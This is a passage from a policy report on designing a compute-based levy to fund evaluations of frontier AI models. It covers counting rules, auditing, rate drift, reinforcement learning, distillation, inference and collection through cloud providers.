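| Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | Counted | No explicit rule | Counted | Counted |
| Discarded runs and experiments | Not counted | Not counted | Not counted | Not mentioned |
| Generating synthetic data | Counted unless the data is public | No explicit rule | Not counted if reusable | Not mentioned |
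| Training a "teacher" model for distillation | Not counted | No explicit rule | Not counted | Not mentioned |
| Combining trained models | All parts counted | All parts counted if trained further together | Depends on the method | Not mentioned |
| Low-precision operations | Count equally | Count equally | Count equally | No distinction |
| Permitted imprecision | 30% | 5% | Up to 20% left untracked | None stated |

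**Failed runs and experiments.** The three detailed sets of rules exclude this compute because it adds nothing directly to the final model. The exclusion also suits an evaluation levy, since nobody needs to test a discarded model. But a model should count as discarded only if the developer reuses none of its weights (its trained parameters) and does not use it internally. Otherwise a developer could declare a run of 10^26 FLOP abandoned, continue training from a saved copy and avoid a levy of $5 million at the rate above.

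The Commission also leaves out compute for evaluations and red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke harmful behavior. A levy should do the same, because charging developers for testing their models makes little sense. Erben and colleagues warn against a similar exemption for training meant to make models safer, because such training is often hard to separate from training that makes them more capable.

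**Synthetic data.** Developers increasingly train models on text that other models have written. If the developer keeps that text private, the Commission counts the compute used to generate all of it, so a developer that generates 100 samples and keeps the best ten has to count all 100. Erben and colleagues would exclude reusable data from the count, comparing it to text written by people. They also note that it is hard to trace where synthetic data came from, or to treat a firm that generates its own the same way as one that buys it.

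This choice can matter a good deal. Epoch AI estimates that generating synthetic data for Microsoft's phi-4, whose training relied unusually heavily on such data, took about a quarter of the pre-training compute budget. The Commission's exemption for public data also lets developers lower their levy by publishing their data, although doing so helps their competitors.

**Fine-tuning and models built on earlier models.** A levy should clearly count fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, since developers now put so much compute into them. But the Commission and the FRONTIER Act both use a running total, which works for a threshold but would make a levy charge for the same operations repeatedly. Suppose a developer spends 2 × 10^26 FLOP on a base model and turns it into three products, each with another 2 × 10^25. Each product's running total includes the base model, so the three totals add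 up to 6.6 × 10^26 FLOP, for a bill of $33 million. The developer performed only 2.6 × 10^26, for which the bill would be $13 million. A levy should charge for each operation once, in the year the developer performs it, and use running totals only to decide whether a model is over the threshold.

The widest possible rule would make the repetition much worse. *Keep the Future Human* (2023) proposes tracing back every computation that could have affected a model, through any earlier models that helped produce its data, stopping only where a person has significantly changed the input. That would capture capability gained outside the main training run, but the compute used for one old model could be counted in the totals of dozens of later ones.

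In the EU, a developer that builds on another company's model takes on a provider's obligations only if it uses more than a third of the original model's training compute, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. If the developer cannot know that figure and the original is a systemic-risk model, the cutoff is a third of the 10^25 FLOP threshold, or about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, as Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline* explains.

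The FRONTIER Act is less clear, because its wording could treat a startup that fine-tunes a very large downloadable model as the developer of a frontier model. Most of the duties would still not apply to the startup unless it and its affiliates had spent at least $1 billion on AI development over three years. The simplest solution for a levy is to charge each firm only for the computing operations it performs itself.

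**Number formats.** Chips can work faster with shorter, less precise numbers. Halving the length of each number typically doubles a chip's speed, and a model trained with the same number of operations ends up almost as good. It therefore makes sense to count all operations equally, so that a developer that switches from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers halves its chip time but gets the same bill. The collector still has to know which format was used, because a developer that trains in 8-bit but reports the chip's 16-bit peak speed, with the same utilisation, declares only half the compute it used.

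One-bit models could cause disputes over the levy. Erben and colleagues suggest that the 6 in the model formula might fall to about 0.16 for these models, which would cut the bill by 97 percent. But they derive that number from energy savings. Using less energy doesn't mean performing fewer operations, so a levy that charges for operations should count them.

**Permitted errors.** The Commission accepts estimates that are, in the developer's best judgment, accurate to within 30 percent of the reported figure. A developer that always chose the lowest number within that margin would report 77 percent of its true compute (1 ÷ 1.3) and save about $440,000 on the $1.9 million bill above. Erben and colleagues would let developers leave 20 percent untracked, but like the Commission's margin, this allowance was meant for thresholds, where it would rarely matter. A levy needs something closer to the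 Frontier Model Forum's 5 percent, at least for the final bill.

### Checking a declared figure

Erben and colleagues list the records a regulator would need. The hardware count requires utilisation logs for the whole run, the number and type of chips, and the number format used in each phase of training. The model count requires the active parameters, the number of training tokens and the lengths of the texts. Erben and colleagues prefer the hardware count for regulation, partly because developers guard the records for the model count more closely.

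The records are messy. In a cluster of 100,000 chips, some hardware fails about every half hour, so a collector would probably accept averages for the cluster instead of a log for each chip. If one chip runs two jobs at once, current tools can't measure how much of its work belonged to each. The hardware method also measures everything the chips do, including work that the rules exclude. For example, both the Commission and the Frontier Model Forum leave out recomputation, in which a developer repeats calculations to save memory.

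Cloud providers are the most useful outside source of data on training compute. They already hold billing and performance data, and a customer that rents tens of thousands of closely connected chips for three months is very likely training a large model. But their data gives only an upper limit on training compute, and a developer could spread its work across several providers. Cloud providers are also a weak check on developers they own, and they can't check developers that run their own data centers. The EU would also have difficulty getting data from providers outside its jurisdiction, since about three-quarters of data centers are outside Europe.

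The cheaper checks would catch only large lies. Erben and colleagues would treat a gap of more than ten times between a developer's two estimates as evidence of a breach. But honest estimates can differ by a factor of two, and understating compute by that much could halve a developer's levy bill. A regulator could estimate a model's compute from its test scores, though Anthropic's figures suggest that this would now be very imprecise. Energy records can show that a cluster was busy, but not what it was running. Protection for whistleblowers would help in cases of fraud. Tamper-resistant logging on the chips would be a much stronger check, but the technology was not ready when Erben and colleagues wrote in 2025.

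With only a handful of payers, a collector could instead audit chip time the way an accountant audits cash. It would start with the total chip-hours the developer owned or rented that year, checked against purchase records, cloud bills and electricity use. The developer would then have to assign each hour to training, experiments, serving customers or idle time. Omitting a large run would leave hours unaccounted for. A developer could still label training as an experiment, and detecting that would require an auditor who can read the job records and question staff. The more kinds of computing the law exempts, the more of these judgments the auditor has to make.

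### Why a fixed rate drifts

Training compute for frontier language models has been growing about fivefold a year, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026. The combined training compute of all payers may grow more slowly than that of the largest runs, because it can't outgrow the supply of chips for long unless developers divert chips from other uses. Emberson estimates in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* that the world's AI computing capacity has grown by a factor of about 3.3 a year since 2022. The computing power of newly sold chips is growing by a factor of about 2.5 a year, and if that continues, growth in total capacity will slow toward the same rate.

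The table below shows what happens to a levy that initially raises $100 million at $50,000 per 10^24 FLOP. It assumes evaluation costs grow 20 percent a year, so evaluators need $144 million after two years.

| Yearly growth of the base | Proceeds after one year | Proceeds after two years | Rate that would raise $144m after two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 times | $250m | $625m | $11,500 |
| 3.3 times | $330m | $1,089m | $6,600 |
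| 5 times | $500m | $2,500m | $2,900 |

Even at the slowest growth rate in the table, the levy would raise more than four times what the evaluators need by the second year. A legislature could write a yearly cut in the levy rate into the law, but it would have to guess how fast compute will grow, and the right levy rate after two years differs by a factor of four across the table. The levy base could also shrink if developers found more ways to improve capability outside large training runs.

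As hardware gets cheaper, a levy at a fixed rate per FLOP becomes a larger share of a developer's computing bill, even if the developer's compute doesn't grow. Erben and colleagues cite estimates that 10^25 FLOP costs about $7 million and that the price of an operation falls by a factor of about 1.35 a year. At that cost, a levy of $50,000 per 10^24 FLOP adds about 7 percent to the bill. After five years of price declines at that rate, the same levy would add about 32 percent.

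Dividing a budget by each developer's share of total compute avoids both problems. Suppose three developers use 12, 6 and 2 × 10^26 FLOP in a year and split $100 million. They pay $60 million, $30 million and $10 million. If all three use five times as much compute the next year, each still pays the same amount because its share hasn't changed. The calculation doesn't use the price of chips.

Shares still change when developers grow at different speeds. If the first developer only doubles its compute while the others grow fivefold, its bill falls to $37.5 million and the second developer's rises to about $47 million. Errors that every developer makes cancel out, but an error by just one changes what they all pay. In the original example, if only the first developer used the Commission's 30 percent margin to underreport its compute, it would save about $6.4 million, and the other two would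 pay that amount. They would have good reason to demand strict audits, although they couldn't see the first developer's records themselves.

Using shares also does not change the threshold that decides who pays. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts that 103 to 306 models will exceed the EU's 10^25 FLOP threshold by the end of 2028. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, April 2026) reports that experts and EU governments had urged the Commission to update the threshold, but that it had not committed to doing so.

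Under the FRONTIER Act, the Under Secretary of Commerce would review the thresholds at least every two years but could only raise them. The bill's drafters apparently expected compute to keep growing and smaller developers to need relief. But Anthropic's figures suggest that the threshold is too high to cover one leading model. Erben and colleagues discuss setting the threshold at a tenth of the largest known training run. With Grok 4 as the largest, that would be 5 × 10^25 FLOP, half the bill's current figure, so the Under Secretary could not adopt it.

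## Do reinforcement learning, distillation and inference escape a compute levy?

A compute levy covers reinforcement learning if the law counts the compute used to generate practice attempts. Distillation and inference mostly escape, and the obvious fixes either charge for the same operations twice or charge the wrong firms. Developers would use all three methods even without a levy, so most of the shrinkage in the levy's base comes from ordinary technical progress, not avoidance.

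### Reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning uses compute in two stages: the model generates many attempts at a task, then trains on them once a program or another model has graded them. The accounting in *Reuse your FLOPs* (2026) allows two operations per parameter for each token generated, on top of the usual six for each token trained on:

reinforcement learning compute ≈ (2 × parameters × tokens generated) + (6 × parameters × tokens trained on)

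If the developer trains once on every attempt, generation makes up a quarter of the operations, the ratio that *Training Foundation Models with a Single Algorithm* (2026) uses. The share rises quickly if the developer throws attempts away, as it may on hard problems where most attempts fail. The usual formula for training compute then misses most of the work:

| Attempts generated for each one used | Share of operations spent on generation | Share the usual formula counts |
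|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 75% |
| 3 | 50% | 50% |
| 10 | 77% | 23% |
| 30 | 91% | 9% |

Generation takes up far more chip time than these shares suggest, because models generate text one token at a time, which leaves the chips partly idle. The best measurements come from Olmo 3, an open family of models from the Allen Institute for AI. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (Morrison, Smith and Strubell, 2026) found that generating attempts took about eight times as long as training on them. Generation used 87 percent of the energy in the final training stages of the larger reasoning model, with 32 billion parameters.

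Those final stages took 96,561 chip-hours, about 8 percent of the total for that model and its base. The model trained on about 18.7 billion tokens of attempts, so the formula above gives roughly 4.8 × 10^21 FLOP if it used every attempt. That is less than 1 percent of the operations used to train the base model, and 1.4 percent of what the chips could have done in those hours at full speed. The calculation is rough, since some of the hours went to another kind of training and the token count leaves out discarded attempts. Even so, a collector that estimated operations from chip-hours, using a default utilisation of 40 percent, would overstate the figure for this stage by a factor of almost 30.

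Frontier developers publish much less. In June 2025, the AI hardware research firm SemiAnalysis wrote that labs were generally spending little on reinforcement learning compared with pre-training. A month later, xAI released Grok 4 and said it had used ten times as much computing power on reinforcement learning as for Grok 3 (Palazzolo, *Why xAI Spent So Much on Reinforcement Learning*). By January 2026, Kourabi and Patel were attributing major gains in capability to the growth of this training (*RL Environments and RL for Science*, 2026).

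Grok 4 also shows how hard it is to calculate a levy from such statements. In *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (2025), the Oxford researcher Toby Ord repeats a report that xAI used about as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pre-training. He also puts Grok 4's post-training at about 10^26 FLOP, only a fifth of Epoch AI's estimate for the whole model. Both could be right if the report compares chip time rather than operations. In its cost estimates, Epoch AI assumes that chips reach 15 to 35 percent of their top speed in pre-training but only 5 to 20 percent in reinforcement learning. At the previous section's illustrative rate of $50,000 per 10^24 FLOP, the levy on Grok 4's reinforcement learning would be $5 million if it took a fifth of the operations and $12.5 million if it took half. Epoch AI warns that its Grok 4 figures rest on company statements that are often vague.

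The attempts a model generates during reinforcement learning are better read as training than as inference. New York's amended RAISE Act, in the New York State Senate's text, includes computing "for" reinforcement learning, as the FRONTIER Act does, and reinforcement learning is impossible without attempts to learn from. Ord reads the EU's AI Act the same way. A developer could still argue that the attempts are inference, because the model is running, not learning, while it generates them. A levy statute should therefore settle the point explicitly by counting every token the developer generates in order to train a model, including discarded attempts and the work of any model that grades them.

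The hard case is a developer that trains on conversations its customers have already paid for. It seems fair to treat generating those conversations as inference and count only the training. Otherwise the developer would pay the levy for serving its customers. If it trains on everything it collects, this excludes at most a quarter of the operations.

Counting attempts doesn't help if another firm has paid for most of the model. Cursor makes software for programmers. Its *Introducing Composer 2.5* describes how it built a coding model by applying further pre-training and large-scale reinforcement learning to Kimi K2.5, a downloadable model from the Chinese company Moonshot. According to *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*, Composer 2.5 scored 63 on an independent index of coding agents, third behind Claude Opus 4.7 (67) and GPT-5.5 (65).

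Composer 2.5 almost certainly falls below a threshold of 10^26 FLOP. It uses 32 billion parameters for each token, so it would have to train on about 520 trillion tokens to reach the threshold, more than thirty times as many as Llama 3.1 405B. Cursor would therefore owe nothing, and a US levy might never reach Moonshot. Cursor isn't evading the levy, and its next model may well exceed the threshold, since it is training a much larger one from scratch with ten times the compute. But while Composer 2.5 was near the frontier in coding, other developers would have had to pay for its evaluation.

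### Distillation

In distillation, developers train a student model on the outputs of a teacher model. The teacher has already learned which lines of reasoning work, usually through very expensive training, and the student only has to imitate them.

Suppose a teacher model has 400 billion parameters and trains on 50 trillion tokens, which takes 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP. A student model with 30 billion parameters first trains on 15 trillion tokens of ordinary text, which takes 2.7 × 10^24 FLOP. The teacher then generates 100 billion tokens of worked answers, and the student trains on them. Generating the answers takes 8 × 10^22 FLOP and training on them takes about 2 × 10^22. In total, producing the student takes 2.8 × 10^24 FLOP, or 2.3 percent of the teacher's training compute. At the illustrative rate, the levy is $6 million on the teacher and $140,000 on the student.

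Distillation can transfer most of a skill with little additional compute. In January 2025, DeepSeek's R1 scored 79.8 percent on a set of problems from a US mathematics competition. DeepSeek then trained a 32-billion-parameter model from Alibaba on about 800,000 examples, most of them written by R1, and the resulting student model scored 72.6 percent. Applying reinforcement learning directly to the same Alibaba model produced a score of only 47 percent. However, Alibaba had already used roughly as much compute on the student's base model as DeepSeek had on R1's, so the experiment doesn't show that a student with 2 percent of the teacher's total compute would do as well.

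Benchmarks probably overstate the abilities of distilled models too. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) notes that heavily distilled models seem more brittle overall and do disproportionately well on benchmarks. It also suggests that below some size a model is probably too small for strong general abilities, however good its teacher model is. These weaknesses matter less for evaluation than for customers, because a brittle model that can reliably do one dangerous thing still needs testing.

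The teacher model's developer doesn't always agree to distillation. OpenAI said in January 2025 that it had evidence that DeepSeek had distilled its models. In February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and another Chinese company, MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. A firm that distills without permission has a reason to hide it, so a levy rule that relies on firms to declare their teacher models will fail in these cases.

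Developers can also train a model on its own outputs. AlphaGo Zero, a Go-playing system, used search to find better moves than its network would have picked alone. It then trained the network to pick those moves without search, and repeated the cycle. Ord reports that the finished network had a professional-level Elo rating of 3,055 without search and 5,185 with it. He thinks a similar loop might work for language models, but he takes the lack of public success by late 2025 as a reason for doubt.

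Ord points out that the EU's threshold calls for oversight only once a developer puts a model on the EU market, so a company could run this loop privately for a long time. If the loop did work, a compute levy on each year's training operations would have the advantage of charging for the searches as they happened, whether or not the company released anything.

### Two repairs for distillation

In the *Appendixes* to Keep the Future Human, the physicist Anthony Aguirre proposes adding the teacher model's training compute to the student's. This makes sense for his purpose, which is to cap how powerful a model may become, because the student inherits capabilities that took the teacher's compute to produce.

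If used for a levy, Aguirre's rule would charge for the same operations repeatedly, as running totals do. If the developer in the example distills its teacher into five students, it performs 1.34 × 10^26 operations in total and should pay $6.7 million. Under Aguirre's rule, each student's count also includes the teacher's 1.2 × 10^26 operations, which raises the bill to $36.7 million for the same work. The developer would pay more than five times as much as it should, even though the later students probably need much less testing than the first.

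Dividing the teacher's operations among the students would avoid the double charge, but within one company it would only shift charges from one model to another on the same bill. Between companies, the student's developer would need to know the teacher's operation count, which the teacher's developer keeps secret.

A more modest version uses the teacher's compute only to decide whether the student's developer is covered, then charges the developer for its own operations. This covers the right firm but charges it very little. The student's $140,000 is small next to the $2 million that a full evaluation might cost. Only $4,000 of that $140,000 comes from generating the teacher's answers, which the European Commission counts when the data is private.

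New York tried the other fix, naming distilled models in the law. The RAISE Act, as the New York State Senate first printed it, counted any model distilled from a frontier model as a frontier model itself. A later version, New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), counted a distilled model only if its final training run cost more than $5 million at market prices for cloud computing. Future of Privacy Forum's *TFAIA RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2025) lists the distillation clause as a difference from California's law, which otherwise used the same compute test.

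The clause would have been easy to get around. At about $7 million per 10^25 FLOP, the student in the example costs roughly $2 million, well under the floor. The definition covered only "supervised" techniques in which a larger model trains a smaller one "with similar or equivalent capabilities", and a developer could dispute whether its method met each part of that definition. Composer 2.5, for example, learned partly from a copy of itself that had received a hint, so there was no larger teacher. The teacher also had to be a model above 10^26 FLOP, which excluded students trained by other students. And the Act's main duties applied only to developers that had spent more than $100 million training frontier models, so a startup that distilled one good model for $6 million would have been exempt from those duties.

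The amended law dropped the clause. In January, Loring (2026), in *New York's RAISE Act*, still expected it to survive, but the amendments Governor Hochul signed in March replaced the whole article, and the new definition of a frontier model depends only on compute. It counts later training that a developer applies to "a preceding foundation model", so it would cover a developer that keeps training the teacher, but not one that trains a new model on the teacher's answers. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* explains that firms that only use other companies' models, including through a paid connection, are not frontier developers either.

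Legislators could write a tighter clause, but any good one has to depend on whether the student model is nearly as capable as its teacher. If the levy collector can measure that, the levy may as well cover every model that reaches that level of capability, however its developer trained it.

### Inference

Inference compute can raise a model's ability after training. A model can write out a longer chain of reasoning before it answers, or produce many answers and pick the best. Several copies can also split a job and check each other's results. A developer that runs a hundred copies instead of one uses about a hundred times as much inference compute, but its training compute figure stays the same.

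Ord makes the main argument that inference scaling undermines rules based on training compute. He cites evidence that using ten times as much inference compute improves performance about as much as using 3 to 10 times as much pre-training compute. A model trained with 10^24 FLOP and given 10,000 times the usual inference compute might therefore perform like one trained with 10^27 FLOP. Because 10,000 is four factors of ten, his range compounds to the equivalent of 8 × 10^25 to 10^28 FLOP of training, which could be just below the 10^26 threshold or a hundred times the threshold. The illustrative levy would be $50,000 for the 10^24 model and $50 million for the 10^27 model.

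Few users could afford 10,000 times the compute on every question, but someone who wants help with a weapon needs only a few good answers. Ord makes this point about stolen models, and it applies equally to models that anyone can download. He also notes that OpenAI's o3 could use 10,000 times as much compute as o1-mini, the company's smallest reasoning model, so a factor that large is plausible.

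Ord doesn't conclude that governments should abandon compute thresholds. Current methods of scaling inference often reach a plateau beyond which more compute doesn't help. Models trained with a lot of compute also benefit from longer reasoning, so the most capable systems will probably still be those with large training runs. These are good reasons to keep using compute as a filter, but not to use it to calculate how much each developer owes.

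Ord has also argued that developers will have to rely more and more on inference. In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, he estimates from OpenAI's published charts that matching the gain from 100 times more inference takes about 10,000 times more reinforcement learning compute. Developers managed such increases at first because they started from almost nothing, but he expects further ones to become impractical soon. If he is right, the part of AI progress that a compute levy can capture will slow down while the rest continues.

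In a February 2026 reply to Ord, Epoch AI disputed both the number and its importance. The estimate comes from slopes on charts with few data points and no figures on the compute axis, and better training methods since then have probably improved the returns. The cost of reaching a given level of ability also falls by a factor of very roughly 5 to 10 each year. On FrontierMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems, a score of about 27 percent took 43 million output tokens in April 2025 and about 5 million with a newer model that December.

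Epoch AI is probably right that high inference costs won't last for any given task. Falling costs ease an economic worry but make the problem for a levy somewhat worse. If reaching an ability through heavy inference costs $50,000 this year and $5,000 next year, more people can get it from models with small training runs.

None of the counting rules in the previous section includes the compute that customers use after release. The EU's code of practice requires developers to take inference into account when they assess a model's risks. This makes evaluation more expensive, because testers have to give the model as much time and as many attempts as a determined user would, but it doesn't add to the compute on which a levy is charged.

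### Charging for all AI compute

Ord suggests lowering the threshold for models that a developer has prepared for heavy inference, perhaps to 10^24 FLOP of pre-training, while keeping 10^26 for the rest. He admits that this would make the threshold less clear. The levy would also apply to many more developers, each owing very little.

A government could instead charge for all AI computing, including inference. This would add little to prices. A model that uses 32 billion parameters per token needs about 6.4 × 10^16 FLOP to generate a million tokens, so the illustrative rate would add a third of a cent. Cursor charges $2.50 for a million tokens of output from a model that size. The rate could also be much lower. Cursor describes Colossus 2, a data center it is using, as having the equivalent of a million H100 chips. Running at 10 percent of top speed, those chips would perform about 3 × 10^27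 operations in a year and owe $156 million at the illustrative rate, more than the evaluation budget in this report's starting case.

*Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (You, 2026) finds that the leading developers still account for less than half of AI computing. Most of a general charge on compute would therefore fall on firms that rank advertisements, read medical scans or run a small model on their own machines, and nobody proposes to evaluate their systems for catastrophic risk. The collector would have to audit thousands of payers instead of a handful. The charge would also cover the AI systems that companies use to monitor other AI systems, unless the law exempted them, and an exemption would lead to disputes over which systems qualify.

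A better levy would charge only frontier developers, but for all the compute they use. Auditors would no longer have to decide whether a given chip-hour went to training, a failed experiment, reinforcement learning or answering a customer's question, and developers would lose most of their opportunities to relabel compute.

The weakness of a levy on inference is that it grows with the number of customers. A chatbot with ten times as many users may deserve somewhat more scrutiny, but it doesn't need ten times as many tests. The levy would work much like one on sales, except that inference is harder to measure reliably. Developers that publish their weights would also escape most of it, because other companies run their models. Moonshot, for example, would pay nothing for the computing that Cursor's customers use.

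### Avoidance and honest change

A change counts as avoidance if the developer would not have made it without the levy. By that test, there would probably be little avoidance in how developers build models. Training with 10^26 FLOP costs about $70 million at the price above, and the levy adds $5 million. Even without the levy, a developer would already be looking for ways to do without the run to save the $70 million. The exception is a developer close to the threshold, where a small cut in compute could remove the whole charge.

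Relabelling is a more realistic danger, because it costs almost nothing. A developer might report a model's practice attempts in reinforcement learning as customer service, or buy training data from an affiliate that ran the teacher model. Where the computing happens doesn't show whether a developer is trying to avoid the levy. Olmo 3's developers used 4.9 million chip-hours on a government supercomputer to generate synthetic data, for ordinary reasons. The law should therefore count any computing that an affiliate or contractor does for a developer's training, wherever the chips are, and leave the auditor to look for misdescribed work.

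Changes in method that aren't meant to avoid the levy call for a different response, and much of this change happens in experiments that the usual rules don't count. Morrison and colleagues found that experiments, failed runs and other development work took 82 percent of Olmo 3's chip-hours, not including synthetic data. They cite an estimate by Denain and Wu that final training runs took only 10 to 23 percent of research computing at three major AI companies. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* describes how developers use experiments to find better training recipes. A better recipe reaches the same ability with a smaller final run, so exempting experiments favors the developers that are best at them. This is a fair argument for counting experiments, even though discarded models don't need testing.

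Technical changes that aren't meant to avoid the levy haven't shrunk its base so far, because the largest training runs are still growing. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* lists a September 2025 analysis of why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5, but the analysis's title adds that GPT-6 probably won't. The changes mostly affect how developers split the bill. Suppose two developers each use 10^26 FLOP and each pay $50 million towards a $100 million evaluation budget. If the second learns to build an equally capable model with 2 × 10^25 FLOP, its share falls to about $17 million and the first developer's rises to about $83 million, although the evaluators have the same amount of work.

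### What training compute still predicts

Training compute is still a decent guide to which companies are at the frontier. Developers can also estimate it before training starts, which helps an evaluator that has to hire in advance.

Among the leading developers, compute predicts very little. Grok 4 trained on more data than any earlier model, but Transformer reports that reviewers did not find it markedly better than GPT-5 or Claude Opus 4. Compute also doesn't measure how often a developer changes its models, how widely it uses them internally or how good its safeguards are, and those probably affect the cost of evaluation more. Ord suggests that hidden progress inside companies may strengthen the case for regulating the developer as a whole instead of each model. A levy could follow the same approach, with developers qualifying through either a 10^26 FLOP threshold or a capability test,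 so that one like Cursor is covered when its model is good enough. The amount each developer owes would then need to be based on something other than compute.

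## Can cloud providers collect a levy on compute spending?

Cloud providers could collect a levy from OpenAI and Anthropic, which rent nearly all their computing, but could collect little from Google, Meta or xAI, which mostly use chips that they or their parent companies own. Outside companies would therefore not bill for about half of the leading developers' computing, so cloud providers' invoices are more useful for checking what developers declare than for raising the money.

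A levy on all of a developer's compute spending has the same advantage as a charge on all its compute, since nobody has to separate training from inference.

### How collection would work

The levy could work like income tax withholding, in which an employer deducts tax from wages and sends it to the government. An evaluation fund would publish a list of covered developers and their affiliates. Each month, cloud providers would add a percentage to the bills of those on the list and send the money to the fund, with a statement of what they had billed. After each year, each developer would file a return for all its computing and get credit for what its providers had collected.

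The rate could be very small. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026), OpenAI expected to spend $50 billion on compute in 2026. Anthropic reportedly planned to spend about $6 billion in the second quarter, or $24 billion a year at that pace. Raising the starting case's $93 million from their combined $74 billion would require a rate of 0.126 percent, or $1.26 per $1,000 of compute spending.

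In 2025 the two companies' cloud bills came to only $23.1 billion, so raising the same budget would have required a rate of 0.4 percent. If that rate had been fixed in law, it would have raised almost $300 million in 2026. The fund should therefore set the rate from its budget. Providers would have to collect at a provisional rate, because the year's total spending isn't known when the first invoices go out, and settle the difference in the annual return.

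Six companies could collect most of the levy. OpenAI rents computing power mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave. Anthropic rents mainly from Amazon and Google, and added SpaceX and CoreWeave in 2026.

*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) argues that providers should act as intermediaries for AI regulators, much as banks check identities and keep records under anti-money-laundering rules. A levy on spending would require less from providers than counting operations, because they could calculate it from customers' bills. The paper also suggests that providers could restrict service for customers that break the rules, which would be a strong penalty for not paying the levy.

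A provider has to know who its customer is, because a developer could rent through an affiliate or a reseller. In 2023, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 told the Commerce Department to have US providers verify foreign customers' identities and report any that trained highly capable models. Heim and colleagues wanted to extend these requirements to domestic customers working at frontier scale. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, so a levy law would probably need its own rule for identifying customers.

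Withholding is most useful when a government has to collect from millions of taxpayers. An evaluation fund could invoice OpenAI and Anthropic directly, but it couldn't easily get an independent record of their spending from them. Requiring cloud providers to report what they bill the developers would supply that record, even if the developers paid the levy themselves.

### Who owns the chips

The table gives Epoch AI's median estimates of the computing power that five developers used at the end of 2025, in units equal to one Nvidia H100 chip. SpaceXAI is the former xAI, which SpaceX has acquired.

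| Developer | Computing used (H100 equivalents) | Share rented from other companies | Change in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | Virtually all | Planned to roughly triple its compute spending |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | None counted | Google agreed to rent 110,000 chips from SpaceX from October |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | Virtually all | Agreed to pay SpaceX $1.25 billion a month |
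| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | About 9% | A $14.2 billion contract with CoreWeave was due to start |
| SpaceXAI | 0.64 million | Up to about 10% | SpaceX began renting chips to competitors |

About 3.1 million of the 6.1 million chips are rented. The figures for Google and Meta are rough because neither company publishes how much of its computing goes to its AI lab. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives a range of 1.0 to 2.5 million for Google DeepMind, so the rented share could be several percentage points higher or lower.

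Heim and colleagues anticipated this problem and wrote that an AI company should not escape the rules by treating its computing as internal. The rule is right, but a provider would collect the levy by adding a percentage to an invoice, and an internal transfer has no invoice.

The rented share is also likely to change. OpenAI and Anthropic are reportedly interested in owning computing capacity, and Epoch AI notes that Anthropic planned to buy a large number of Google's AI chips in 2026. Google and SpaceX are partly moving the other way, by renting capacity to or from other developers. A levy that applied only to rented chips would give developers a small extra reason to buy, and its proceeds would depend on financing decisions unrelated to evaluation.

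### What a cloud bill leaves out

A cloud bill can understate how much computing a developer uses. Microsoft, Amazon and Google have all invested in developers they serve, and a provider can invest by giving computing credits instead of cash. If a provider gives a developer $1 billion of computing in exchange for shares, the bill may show nothing due, and a levy of 0.126 percent on cash payments would miss $1.26 million. A discount in return for a share of the developer's revenue also lowers the bill. The levy should therefore be based on the price that unrelated customers pay for the same service, whatever form the developer's payment takes.

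Cloud companies also run developers' models for their own customers. Anthropic pays for the computing behind those products, so the levy would cover it. OpenAI doesn't pay for the computing Microsoft uses to run its models. That computing could be up to a quarter the size of the fleet OpenAI rents for itself. Two developers with similar sales through cloud companies could therefore owe quite different amounts unless the law specifies which company this computing counts toward.

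Who bears the levy under a long contract can depend on whom the law makes liable. Large deals typically last five years, according to SemiAnalysis. If the provider is liable and has promised a fixed price, it may have to absorb the levy until the contract ends. If the developer is liable and the provider only collects, the levy can be added to the contract price from the first month. The law should also apply the levy when the provider delivers the computing, since a developer could otherwise avoid it by paying years in advance before the levy starts.

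Even if cloud bills are accurate, a levy on spending depends on the price of chips as well as the number used. A one-year rental of an H100 cost about $3 an hour in 2023, while a three-year contract cost about $1.30 an hour in August 2025. A developer still paying the older price would owe more than twice as much in levies for the same chip.

A levy on spending would also charge developers less if they use cheaper chips, though there is no reason to think those chips make their models cheaper to evaluate. Anthropic's 2025 cloud bill was 42 percent of OpenAI's, but according to an OpenAI memo to investors, Anthropic's electrical capacity at the end of that year was about three-quarters of OpenAI's. Cheaper chips from Amazon and Google may explain part of the gap, and Anthropic may also have added much of its capacity late in the year. If the two companies split $93 million, Anthropic would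 pay about $27 million based on spending but $38 million based on Epoch AI's count of computing capacity.

A cloud provider can also rent chips from another company and then rent them out to its own customers. Google rents chips to Anthropic and now rents chips from SpaceX. If it rented SpaceX's chips on to Anthropic, a levy on every covered customer's bill would apply twice to the same chips. Sales taxes commonly exempt goods bought for resale, and a levy would need the same exemption.

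### Moving the work

The most common objection to charging for computing is that the work will move abroad. Ostertag (2026) argues this in *Taxing AI Compute Would Be a Mistake*, written for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank. Lautz, DiSalvo and Watson (2026) make a similar argument against two data center bills in *New Congressional Data Center Tax Proposals Threaten US AI Investment*, and add that a 4 percent tax on gross receipts can take 40 percent of a company's net income, or 200 percent if its margins are thin.

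These objections are reasonable for a tax meant to raise general revenue, but they are much weaker for a levy of 0.126 percent. At the same profit margins, a provider that had to absorb the whole levy would lose about 1 to 6 percent of its net income. OpenAI would owe about $63 million on $50 billion of computing, too little to justify rebuilding its data centers in another country.

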